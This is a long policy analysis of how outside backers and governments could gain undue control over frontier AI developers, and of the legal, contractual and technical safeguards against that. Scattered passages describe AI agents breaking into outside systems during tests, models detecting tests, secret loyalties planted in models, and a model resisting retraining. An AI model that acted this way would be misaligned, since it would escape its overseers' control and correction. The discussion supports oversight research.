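| An official's private interest | Prosecutors and ethics officials | The official took part in a decision that affected their own finances | Criminal penalties | No fixed limit |

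Real cases can take much longer than these limits, because officials may gather facts for months before the legal clock starts.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's competition regulator (the CMA), describes three levels of control:

- With material influence, a backer can affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market.
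- With de facto control, it can determine that policy without a majority of the votes.
- With legal control, it holds a controlling interest.

A rise to a higher level counts as a new merger. Officials consider votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts together, and ask whether the developer has come to depend on the backer. A company with no votes could therefore have material influence if it supplied all of a developer's chips.

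European Union law sets a higher threshold. Fortune (2024) quotes a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, as saying that officials must first find "a change of control on a lasting basis". A backer with material influence may have far less control than that.

### Why Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI escaped merger review

The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. But the CMA normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or becomes public, so it could no longer review Microsoft's acquisition of that influence. In 2019 it had seen no need to investigate OpenAI, which sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, officials did not investigate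 the deal because they thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed.

That left the question of whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to exert "a high degree of influence", and that it had used its position as largest funder to shape OpenAI's commercial policy. But OpenAI had also found new investors and pursued business that did not suit Microsoft. In the dispute over Altman's dismissal, the CMA judged that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice, and its influence on the choice of new directors was not decisive.

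In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, the companies also changed their contract so that Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA gave this particular weight when it decided that Microsoft did not have control. Companies under investigation can therefore affect the result by loosening their ties before the decision. The new terms made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but the CMA could not make Microsoft keep them because it had found no merger. It could only open another case if Microsoft later gained control.

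OpenAI also changed its evidence. In December 2023 it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. Nine months later it described levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs, with examples of their use. By then OpenAI was preparing to restructure and had reason to want better terms from Microsoft. An assessor should therefore ask a developer about its backer more than once and check the answers against internal documents.

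By June 2024, the European Commission had already found after a thorough review that Microsoft had no lasting control of OpenAI, according to Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The Commission then asked Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competition, a question that does not depend on control. Vestager also wanted to stop large companies from avoiding merger rules by hiring a start-up's staff in bulk, Fortune (2024) reports. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring from the AI developer Inflection as a reviewable merger, though it cleared the deal. If OpenAI's employees accepted an offer like the one Nadella made them, it could therefore lead to a review.

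### The decisions on Anthropic's backers

Google and Amazon avoided a full review of their partnerships with Anthropic for different reasons. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat. It could advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues, but other investors had similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic bought compute from both Google and Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Officials read many internal documents, found mostly technical discussions, and saw no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

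The Competition and Markets Authority's decision in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* was based on the companies' size and did not settle whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply 25 per cent of any product or service in Britain. Amazon nevertheless had a right to hear of any potential change of control over Anthropic in time to make a counteroffer. Such a right could discourage other buyers, who would know that Amazon could outbid them.

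Google had held certain rights under a side letter since October 2022, but the CMA first learned of them in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. A regulator that relied on press releases would have missed these rights, so every inquiry into a partnership should begin with an order to produce all side letters and amendments.

### How partnerships avoid merger law

Merger law works best when control passes on a particular day. A partnership can deepen for years through new contracts and funding without reaching the next legal threshold. Suppose regulators scored influence from 0 to 100, with material influence starting at 25 and control at 80. A backer could rise from 26 to 79 without triggering a new review, even though a rise from 79 to 81 would trigger one.

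Small developers also escape review when their backers may have the most bargaining power. Britain reduced this problem in January 2025, when the CMA gained the power to review some deals in which one party already has a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British turnover, even if the developer sells little there. The CMA must still find that the backer has at least material influence over the developer, so the new test would not have changed the result for Google.

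In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy any part of another's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. The Act exempts shares bought solely as an investment. But buyers of non-voting shares generally do not have to notify the authorities in advance, so officials may learn of the deal only after it closes.

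Slow decisions are a further weakness. According to the timetable in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025, almost 15 months after it first asked for comments, and announced its decision the next day. That wait was about nine times as long as the typical leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. The Google inquiry took 16 weeks from the invitation to comment, partly because the relationship was simpler.

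Legislators could require developers to report any backer that supplies more than, say, half of their compute or new funding, regardless of its voting rights. Each large extension of the backer's contract would restart the deadline for review. Regulators could then require a second supplier or an end to exclusivity before the developer became more dependent on the backer. These conditions would usually be better than a ban, which might leave the developer without enough compute to compete with its backer.

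### Screening a foreign state's investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. It can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control here means the power to decide important matters for the business, even if the investor never uses that power or holds it only through a contract.

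Since 2018 CFIUS can also review some smaller stakes in companies that make critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data on Americans. The size of the stake does not matter, but the investor must gain at least one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to the board
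- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

A truly passive investor gets none of these rights. A stake of 10 per cent or less of the votes does not count as control if the investor holds it only as a passive investment. A Gulf fund that bought 1 per cent of OpenAI without special rights would therefore probably fall outside both tests. If the fund also received an observer seat, CFIUS could review the deal, provided the smaller-stake rules covered OpenAI. An assessor should check every document the parties signed for such rights, since a stake described as passive may still carry them.

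Most filings are voluntary, but a foreign state with a large enough interest in an investor must generally notify CFIUS if that investor is buying at least 25 per cent of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. CFIUS can attach conditions, such as limits on who may see technical data, and the president can block a deal or order a sale. If the parties close without clearance, CFIUS can open a case years later.

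This law covers only part of the Gulf arrangements. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is not an investment in an American business, so the government has to control it through export licences. A company that promises a large contract to a developer without buying shares may also avoid screening.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers more kinds of transaction. Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include some AI work. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give material influence, as well as purchases of assets such as technical know-how. That power might cover a licence to use a developer's model weights. The Act also applies to British investors, so an investor cannot avoid it by using a domestic nominee. A first review takes up to 30 working days. A full review adds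 30, and ministers can extend it by another 45. A deal that needs approval but closes without it is legally void.

Both systems leave the decision to the executive. That is reasonable when ministers want to keep a foreign state out, but it gives little protection when they want its money. American courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens security, and no rival can force him to make such a finding. If officials had a private tie to the investor, as in the World Liberty case, the screening body would answer to the people with the conflict of interest. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring CFIUS to report every foreign state investment it clears in a frontier developer, and its reasons, to both parties' committee leaders.

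### Challenging favours from a developer's own government

A company that loses an American government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office. If the company files in time, the agency must usually suspend the contract until the office decides, which it does within 100 days. The office can only make recommendations, though agencies usually follow them, while the Court of Federal Claims can issue binding orders.

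The Pentagon can avoid much of this process by using agreements called "other transactions", which let it buy prototypes outside the normal purchasing rules. The Government Accountability Office generally reviews only whether an agency was allowed to use such an agreement, not whether it chose the right company. Export licences are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted licensing decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies. An official who wanted to favour one developer and avoid a legal challenge would therefore be safer using a licence than a contract.

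Court review works best when a penalty directly harms a company. Anthropic won a temporary order against one Pentagon measure in 17 days, but the final rulings took more than five months and reached opposite results. A rival that merely received less help than a favoured developer would often struggle to prove an injury that a court could remedy.

Under European Union state aid law, member states must generally get the Commission's approval before giving selective aid that could distort trade between them, and the Commission can make companies repay illegal aid with interest. The United States has no general equivalent. France would need approval to give Mistral cheap loans that no private lender would offer, but the American government could offer similar loans to a developer if an existing programme allowed it.

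### Who approves a state shareholding

Requiring legislative approval would make the government explain a shareholding publicly before buying it. But the Trump administration has often used powers and money that Congress had already granted for other purposes. Most of the money for the Intel stake came from grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act. CBS News reports that in another deal, the Department of Energy deferred a company's loan payments in return for warrants to buy its shares. A law that required a vote only on new spending would not cover either deal.

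A better rule would cover every way the state can acquire shares, warrants or vetoes. It could require officials to publish the terms, say who may vote the shares and set a date for selling the stake. For AI developers, it could also bar anyone who manages the stake from taking part in decisions on export licences or contracts.

Congress may soon examine the existing stakes. Democrats won control in the November 2026 midterm elections, and some had already asked for documents about several mining and materials companies. From January 2027 they can issue subpoenas and attach conditions to spending bills, but they need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto.

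### The executive's weakness as its own enforcer

American criminal law forbids most executive officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. An official who owned many Nvidia shares and helped award the company a contract could be prosecuted under this law, but the president could not. The Constitution also forbids federal officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. During Trump's first term, opponents sued over foreign governments' spending at his hotels, but the courts never finally decided whether he had broken this rule.

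Even where the law covers an official, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president appoints its leaders. An ethics office can give advice but cannot easily discipline the people who control its budget. These rules therefore restrain junior officials better than the senior ones whose favour would help a developer most.

State attorneys general offer a partial remedy, because voters elect most of them and the president cannot dismiss them. They can enforce federal competition law as well as their own states' competition and consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The case shows that states are willing to act against a leading developer, though it does not concern outside backing. Attorneys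 general are less able to investigate a secret arrangement in Washington, since the federal government can withhold its files. They may also be reluctant to weaken a company that employs many of their residents.

### What recent AI laws cover

Most recent AI laws govern how developers manage dangerous models. They have much less to say about who controls a developer.

| Law | Main duties | Highest penalty | Who enforces it |
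|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

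The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the three laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers could help uncover a secret loyalty if officials suspected one, but the Commission cannot use them just because one backer owns too much of a developer. The Act's code of practice names four risks for every signatory to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems most useful in a coup.

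SB 53 has a similar gap. It defines catastrophic risk mainly as a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A chief executive's use of obedient AI systems to seize power could fall outside this definition, because the chief executive would be supervising them closely. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes, including by insiders. This requirement could help expose a recruited employee, but a change that the chief executive ordered might count as authorised.

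The same questions apply to Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 audit laws. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan will learn about concentrated control only if the plan covers it. Legislators could make such audits more useful by asking auditors to identify every party with a veto, early access to models or the power to change the models' instructions.

### Whether employees can report a backer

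Employees may be the only people who know about a secret arrangement, so their legal protection matters. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety researcher who found a dangerous hidden loyalty would have a good claim to protection, but an accountant who found a secret voting agreement might not, because accounting isn't safety work and the agreement falls outside the statute's definition of risk.

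Other laws may help the accountant. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. American securities law protects people who report fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. Someone who reported a listed developer for lying about a large backer could therefore receive a large reward. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

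All these laws protect reports of unlawful conduct more reliably than reports of dangerous but legal conduct. An agreement to give one investor the strongest model six months early, for example, may be legal. If the law explicitly required companies to disclose such agreements, regulators would learn of the disclosed ones, and employees could safely report any others because concealing them would be unlawful.

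### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships the agency studied earlier. The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents entered outside websites or computer systems during tests.

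On 14 October the agency sent each of the two companies more than 50 pages of demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. As of 4 November, it had not announced any formal action or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae.

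The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could require a developer to correct false claims or improve its safeguards. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models. But the FTC could do little about a backer under this law unless the developer had misled consumers about the backer's role, for example by promising independence while secretly letting an investor influence its models' answers.

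The inquiry also tests the FTC's independence. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chair, helps to lead a presidential task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. Ferguson is therefore investigating companies that the administration wants to promote. This does not show that he will be lenient, and the demands so far look serious. Outside observers should compare how the agency treats Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded, with how it treats developers on better terms with the White House.

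### Whether strict rules protect the largest developers

Rules meant to limit powerful companies can strengthen them. Suppose an audit costs every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's recent annualised revenue, but 20 per cent of revenue for a start-up with annual sales of $50 million. A licensing system could do more harm, because established developers would have the lawyers and government contacts to get licences first and could help write the conditions.

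The companies' lobbying is not conclusive evidence of who would benefit. Some of the largest backers fund campaigns against regulation, while Anthropic funds campaigns for it. Either side may be sincere and still have a commercial interest. Barnett lists company influence as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but he considers it reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model.

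To avoid burdening small developers, SB 53 reserves most of its duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold suits ordinary start-ups but could miss a developer with a very rich backer. For example, a laboratory that had received $10 billion from a state fund but had not yet sold anything would fall below it. In rules about backing, legislators should therefore base thresholds on the money and compute that a developer and its affiliates have received.

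Another approach is to put duties only on companies that already have market power. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the American government's 1956 settlement of a competition case against the telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T had to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists found that inventions building on these patents rose by 15 per cent outside telecommunications, and small and medium-sized companies made many of them. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had withheld inventions that might have hurt its business, such as the answering machine.

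A similar settlement today could require a dominant cloud company to sell compute to its partner's rivals on equal terms, or stop it from demanding exclusivity. Compulsory licences should cover only models that have passed safety tests, because someone misusing a frontier model's weights could do more harm than someone misusing an old telephone patent.

Corrigan also warns that more competition is not always better for innovation. Companies with thin profits have less to spend on research, and rivals may copy their discoveries before those companies earn anything from them. He still recommends acting early, because the structure of the AI market is starting to become fixed.

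The objection is strongest against licences and expensive audits that every developer needs. It is weak against limits on exclusive supply, because these cost a newcomer nothing and may help it get chips. Legislators can test a proposed rule by estimating what it would cost the smallest serious competitor in its first year. They should also make any licensing power expire unless they renew it, and publish records of officials' meetings with developers and their backers.

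## Writing safeguards into contracts, companies and models

Developers, backers and customers can adopt some safeguards without waiting for legislation. They can put limits into contracts, change who appoints a company's directors, train models to refuse certain tasks and let outsiders monitor the work. The people these safeguards restrain can often remove them, and 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might do so once a safeguard becomes inconvenient. An assessor should therefore ask who could remove each safeguard and whether anyone else would find out.

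Davidson and colleagues think even removable safeguards help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came along. They imagine a leader who first considers a coup when an unrestricted AI system recommends it as the best way to reach his goals. Without that system, he might never have tried. They add that it is harder to find an excuse for removing a safeguard that barely slows the work.

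### Contract terms

| Term | What it guards against | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A customer turning the model against its opponents | Both parties together, or a customer that can switch to a more willing supplier |
| Purchases from several suppliers | One developer's flaw or hidden loyalty affecting every system | The buyer, the next time it buys |
| Staged funding | A developer that takes the money and ignores the conditions | The backer, by paying early |
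| Ban on exclusive access | A backer that gets the strongest model alone | Both parties together |
| Notice of changed ownership | An unknown buyer gaining influence | Both parties together, or a seller that hides the real buyer |

These terms work only while at least one party wants them to. If a backer and a developer both want the backer to have the strongest model first, they can ignore a ban on exclusive access, and nobody outside the contract can object. One remedy is to let a third party enforce the term and refuse changes to it. For example:

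> The Developer shall not give the Backer access to any model more capable than those it offers to other customers, unless it gives the Evaluator the same access on the same day. The parties may not waive or change this term without the Evaluator's written consent. The Evaluator may enforce this term in court.

A determined party could still get around it:

- The developer could give the backer the same model as everyone else but a thousand times as much compute to run it on.
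- The backer could send its own engineers to work at the developer, where they would use unreleased models as staff.
- The parties could break the term and pay. If early access is worth $5 billion to them, the evaluator has an even chance of noticing and a court would award $1 billion, they should expect to lose only $0.5 billion.
- A government could override the contract. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in this way against Anthropic.

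Better drafting can deal with the first two by limiting the backer's compute and treating its seconded engineers as part of the backer. A quick court order to stop the access would deter the third more than damages would, but no wording can stop the fourth.

Staged funding gives a term more force. If a backer pays $10 billion in five equal stages, a developer that breaks the terms after the second stage stands to lose $6 billion. This does not deter a breach that the backer wants, so each payment should require the evaluator's confirmation, and the backer should not be able to waive that requirement. A clause on changes in ownership should cover shares held through nominees and add together the holdings of people who act as a group.

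Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent developers, but note that this fails if the suppliers all build on one developer's models. Using several suppliers also protects less than it seems to. Davidson suggested that a plotter might need only a tenth of the systems if the rest did nothing. An army that bought equally from four suppliers would get a quarter of its systems from each, and it would need more than ten suppliers to bring every share below a tenth. The other systems' behavior in a crisis may therefore matter more than the number of suppliers.

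The same report describes contracts between developers and governments as especially promising, since they are fairly easy to adopt and could let each side veto a dangerous deployment. But the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows that a government can punish a developer for insisting on such terms. A developer can also enforce limits technically, for example by running the model on its own servers and refusing forbidden requests. Such limits are harder for a customer to ignore, but they also give the developer more power over the customer.

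### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company because it alone appoints the directors, and it can also remove them. This control does not depend on the foundation's stake, which was then about 26 per cent, slightly less than Microsoft's.

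The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the change. They let it proceed after OpenAI made several undertakings:

- A safety committee of the foundation can order safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
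- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the foundation's directors had to be off it too.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Investors do not appoint directors under this arrangement and have no formal power to overrule the safety committee. The greater weakness is that the foundation's directors largely oversee themselves. When the change took effect, Altman and every other foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board. This overlap makes them a poor check on an executive they support. If the board did turn against Altman, staff and investors might revolt as they did in November 2023. The committee's power to halt a release is also less useful for a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

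OpenAI cannot remove the attorneys general, which makes them the most independent part of the arrangement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That case concerns safety, so it is only indirect evidence that he would sue if a backer captured the foundation.

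### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, and its trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The public share sale has made it clearer which shareholders matter. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, an outside backer who wanted to remove the trust would have to win over the founders, who would not need a backer to do it.

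The sale also made secret changes harder. A listed American company must publish amendments to its charter and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. These rules help outsiders notice that someone has weakened the trust, but do not let them stop the change.

Both companies have protected themselves better against investors than against their own leaders. That priority would make sense only if backers were more dangerous than the leaders they strengthen. An assessor should give these structures credit for limiting what a backer can order, but much less for limiting what an executive can do with the backer's money.

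### Rules for the models

Anthropic wants its models to be able to refuse to help with a seizure of power, as soldiers and officials can. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, its version of a model specification, has an absolute rule against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude becomes persuaded that it should help one party gain outsized power, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

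In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Neither customers nor users can override the Model Spec's highest rules. These commitments would cover many of the steps in a seizure of power, but they are less specific about the seizure itself.

Davidson and colleagues propose narrower rules that would be easier to test. Models should refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. No single official should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

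Both developers have written their rules to cover themselves. Anthropic's constitution names Anthropic among the parties that Claude must not help to seize power, and OpenAI applies its principles to all its deployments. In practice neither document can bind its author, for three reasons:

- The developer can rewrite the document and train the next model on the new version.
- It can train other models that do not follow the document. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.
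- Its staff may have versions without safeguards for research. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission to use these, or not training them at all.

A model that resisted retraining could protect its rules from a corrupt executive, but it could also resist an honest engineer correcting a dangerous fault. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine such correction. People therefore have to protect the rules, for example by comparing each new version of the written rules with the last and testing whether the model follows it.

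### When a lawful order removes a check

Suppose a president lawfully dismisses the inspectors who audit the security services, then orders an AI system to take over their work and report only to him. A model required only to obey the law would comply. Davidson and colleagues recognise that some legal acts would help a coup and need rules of their own. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them. The president's process is lawful and perhaps open, but there is no accountability, because the person being inspected is the only one who reads the reports.

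The argument against refusing, as in the Pentagon dispute, is that nobody elected the company that sets the limits. The model may also lack relevant information. For example, the legislature might have approved the dismissals because the inspectors were corrupt, or might already be setting up a replacement. If models refused every order that weakened some check, they would obstruct ordinary reorganisations, and officials would have a good reason to demand models without such rules.

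One useful distinction is between steps that others can still undo and steps that remove their ability to do so. The model could draft the dismissal letters, because a court can reinstate the inspectors. It should refuse to delete their files or to become the only inspector, and it should tell the official why. While people can still do the work, a refusal means only that the president has to find a willing person, which is the same check that existed before AI. Once nobody else can do the work, the same refusal gives the developer a veto. Before governments depend on AI systems that much, legislators should therefore decide which orders need a second approval.

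### Who should have the strongest models

To prevent misuse, a developer will give a dangerous model to as few people as possible, which is also how exclusive access begins. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic kept it from the public and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Fortune (2026) reports that these included large technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic added another 150 organisations in June.

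The restriction was reasonable, and it resembled a recommendation Davidson and colleagues had made a year earlier to give cyber capabilities first to those who defend critical systems, under the supervision of several parties. But Anthropic chose the recipients, and they included Amazon and Google, so two of its largest backers could use the model while most of their smaller competitors could not. Both companies run much of the world's computing infrastructure, which is a good reason to include them. An assessor should ask whether companies with similar infrastructure and no stake in Anthropic got access on the same terms.

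OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra differently in September, releasing the model widely but limiting its full cyber features to a small group. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This does more to prevent exclusive access than withholding the whole model, because the public still gets the model's help with planning and analysis. Unlike withholding, however, it depends on safeguards that users cannot get around.

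If each recipient of a dangerous capability has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting a criminal use it, the yearly chance of at least one such failure is about 10 per cent with 10 recipients and 78 per cent with 150. Protection against exclusive access grows much more slowly. The choice of recipients matters more than their number, because 150 companies that all depend on the same developer are a weaker check than a few institutions that can act independently.

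| Recipient | What it could do with access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Check what a government or developer claims about a model | They act only when somebody brings a case, and would need technical staff |
| Legislatures | Question officials with the help of advice as good as theirs | The majority may support the leader, and members may leak |
| Allied governments | Keep a working model outside the leader's jurisdiction | They have their own ambitions, and spies may steal the model from them |
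| Independent auditors | Look for secret loyalties and verify the developer's reports | The developer can usually end their access |

Auditors are the best choice for finding a problem, but they can do little about it alone. Legislatures and allies can act, so they are better protection against a leader who already has the strongest model. Davidson and colleagues want several representatives of every major party to receive information about dangerous capabilities, which would keep a governing party from withholding it.

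They would also set access by the kind of capability. They would share strategic advice widely, even with foreign governments, because it is more dangerous when only one side has it than when it is widely available. Tools for AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that nobody can build undetected loyalties into a model. They would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them.

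Recent American policy has favoured the executive. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June order would have given federal agencies access to a model 90 days before its release, rather than the month in the signed version. If the head of state is the person to worry about, it would be safer to give congressional staff and the courts' technical experts access at the same time as the agencies.

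### Outside evaluators who work inside developers

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring, and models can sometimes detect a test. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

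Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the most detailed published terms at each company. The terms for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms for Apollo Research come from its own announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from press and blog accounts of it.

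| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property |
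| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learned from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo Research may speak to and often approves the evaluators' team members. Managers are unlikely to put forward a recruited insider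 or a worried engineer.

Anthropic's terms are better but still leave it with considerable control. It chose METR, as OpenAI chose its evaluators, and both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, which applies to the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Either company could end its arrangement, although doing so would attract attention.

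These evaluators may also miss a dangerous backer because they are looking for other problems. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model that the developer's head had made loyal to himself would be doing what he intended. METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic, so it might miss a government's misuse of Claude. Both developers could cheaply extend the work by asking evaluators to check who has access to unrestricted models and to test the models for secret loyalties.

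Time and staff limit what evaluators can find even with good access. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

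1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

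The named areas do not include concentration of power. A company could satisfy all four layers while giving one backer its strongest model, because the auditor checks the controls the company has. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. The lack of a government-appointed auditor has an advantage here, since an auditor the president chose would be badly placed to look for models loyal to the president.

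The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it broke its public promise. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from the promise materially misled investors. But the federal agencies that could enforce the promise belong to an administration that presents the accord as its own success, so state officials and shareholders may have more reason to sue. Customers could also copy the four layers into contracts, which would make the layers binding between the parties.

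By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators at work or under agreement, and OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date, which is a weaker commitment. An assessor can check whether each company has met these dates, and should ask for the auditor's name and contract, because the contract will show who can dismiss the auditor and what the auditor may publish.
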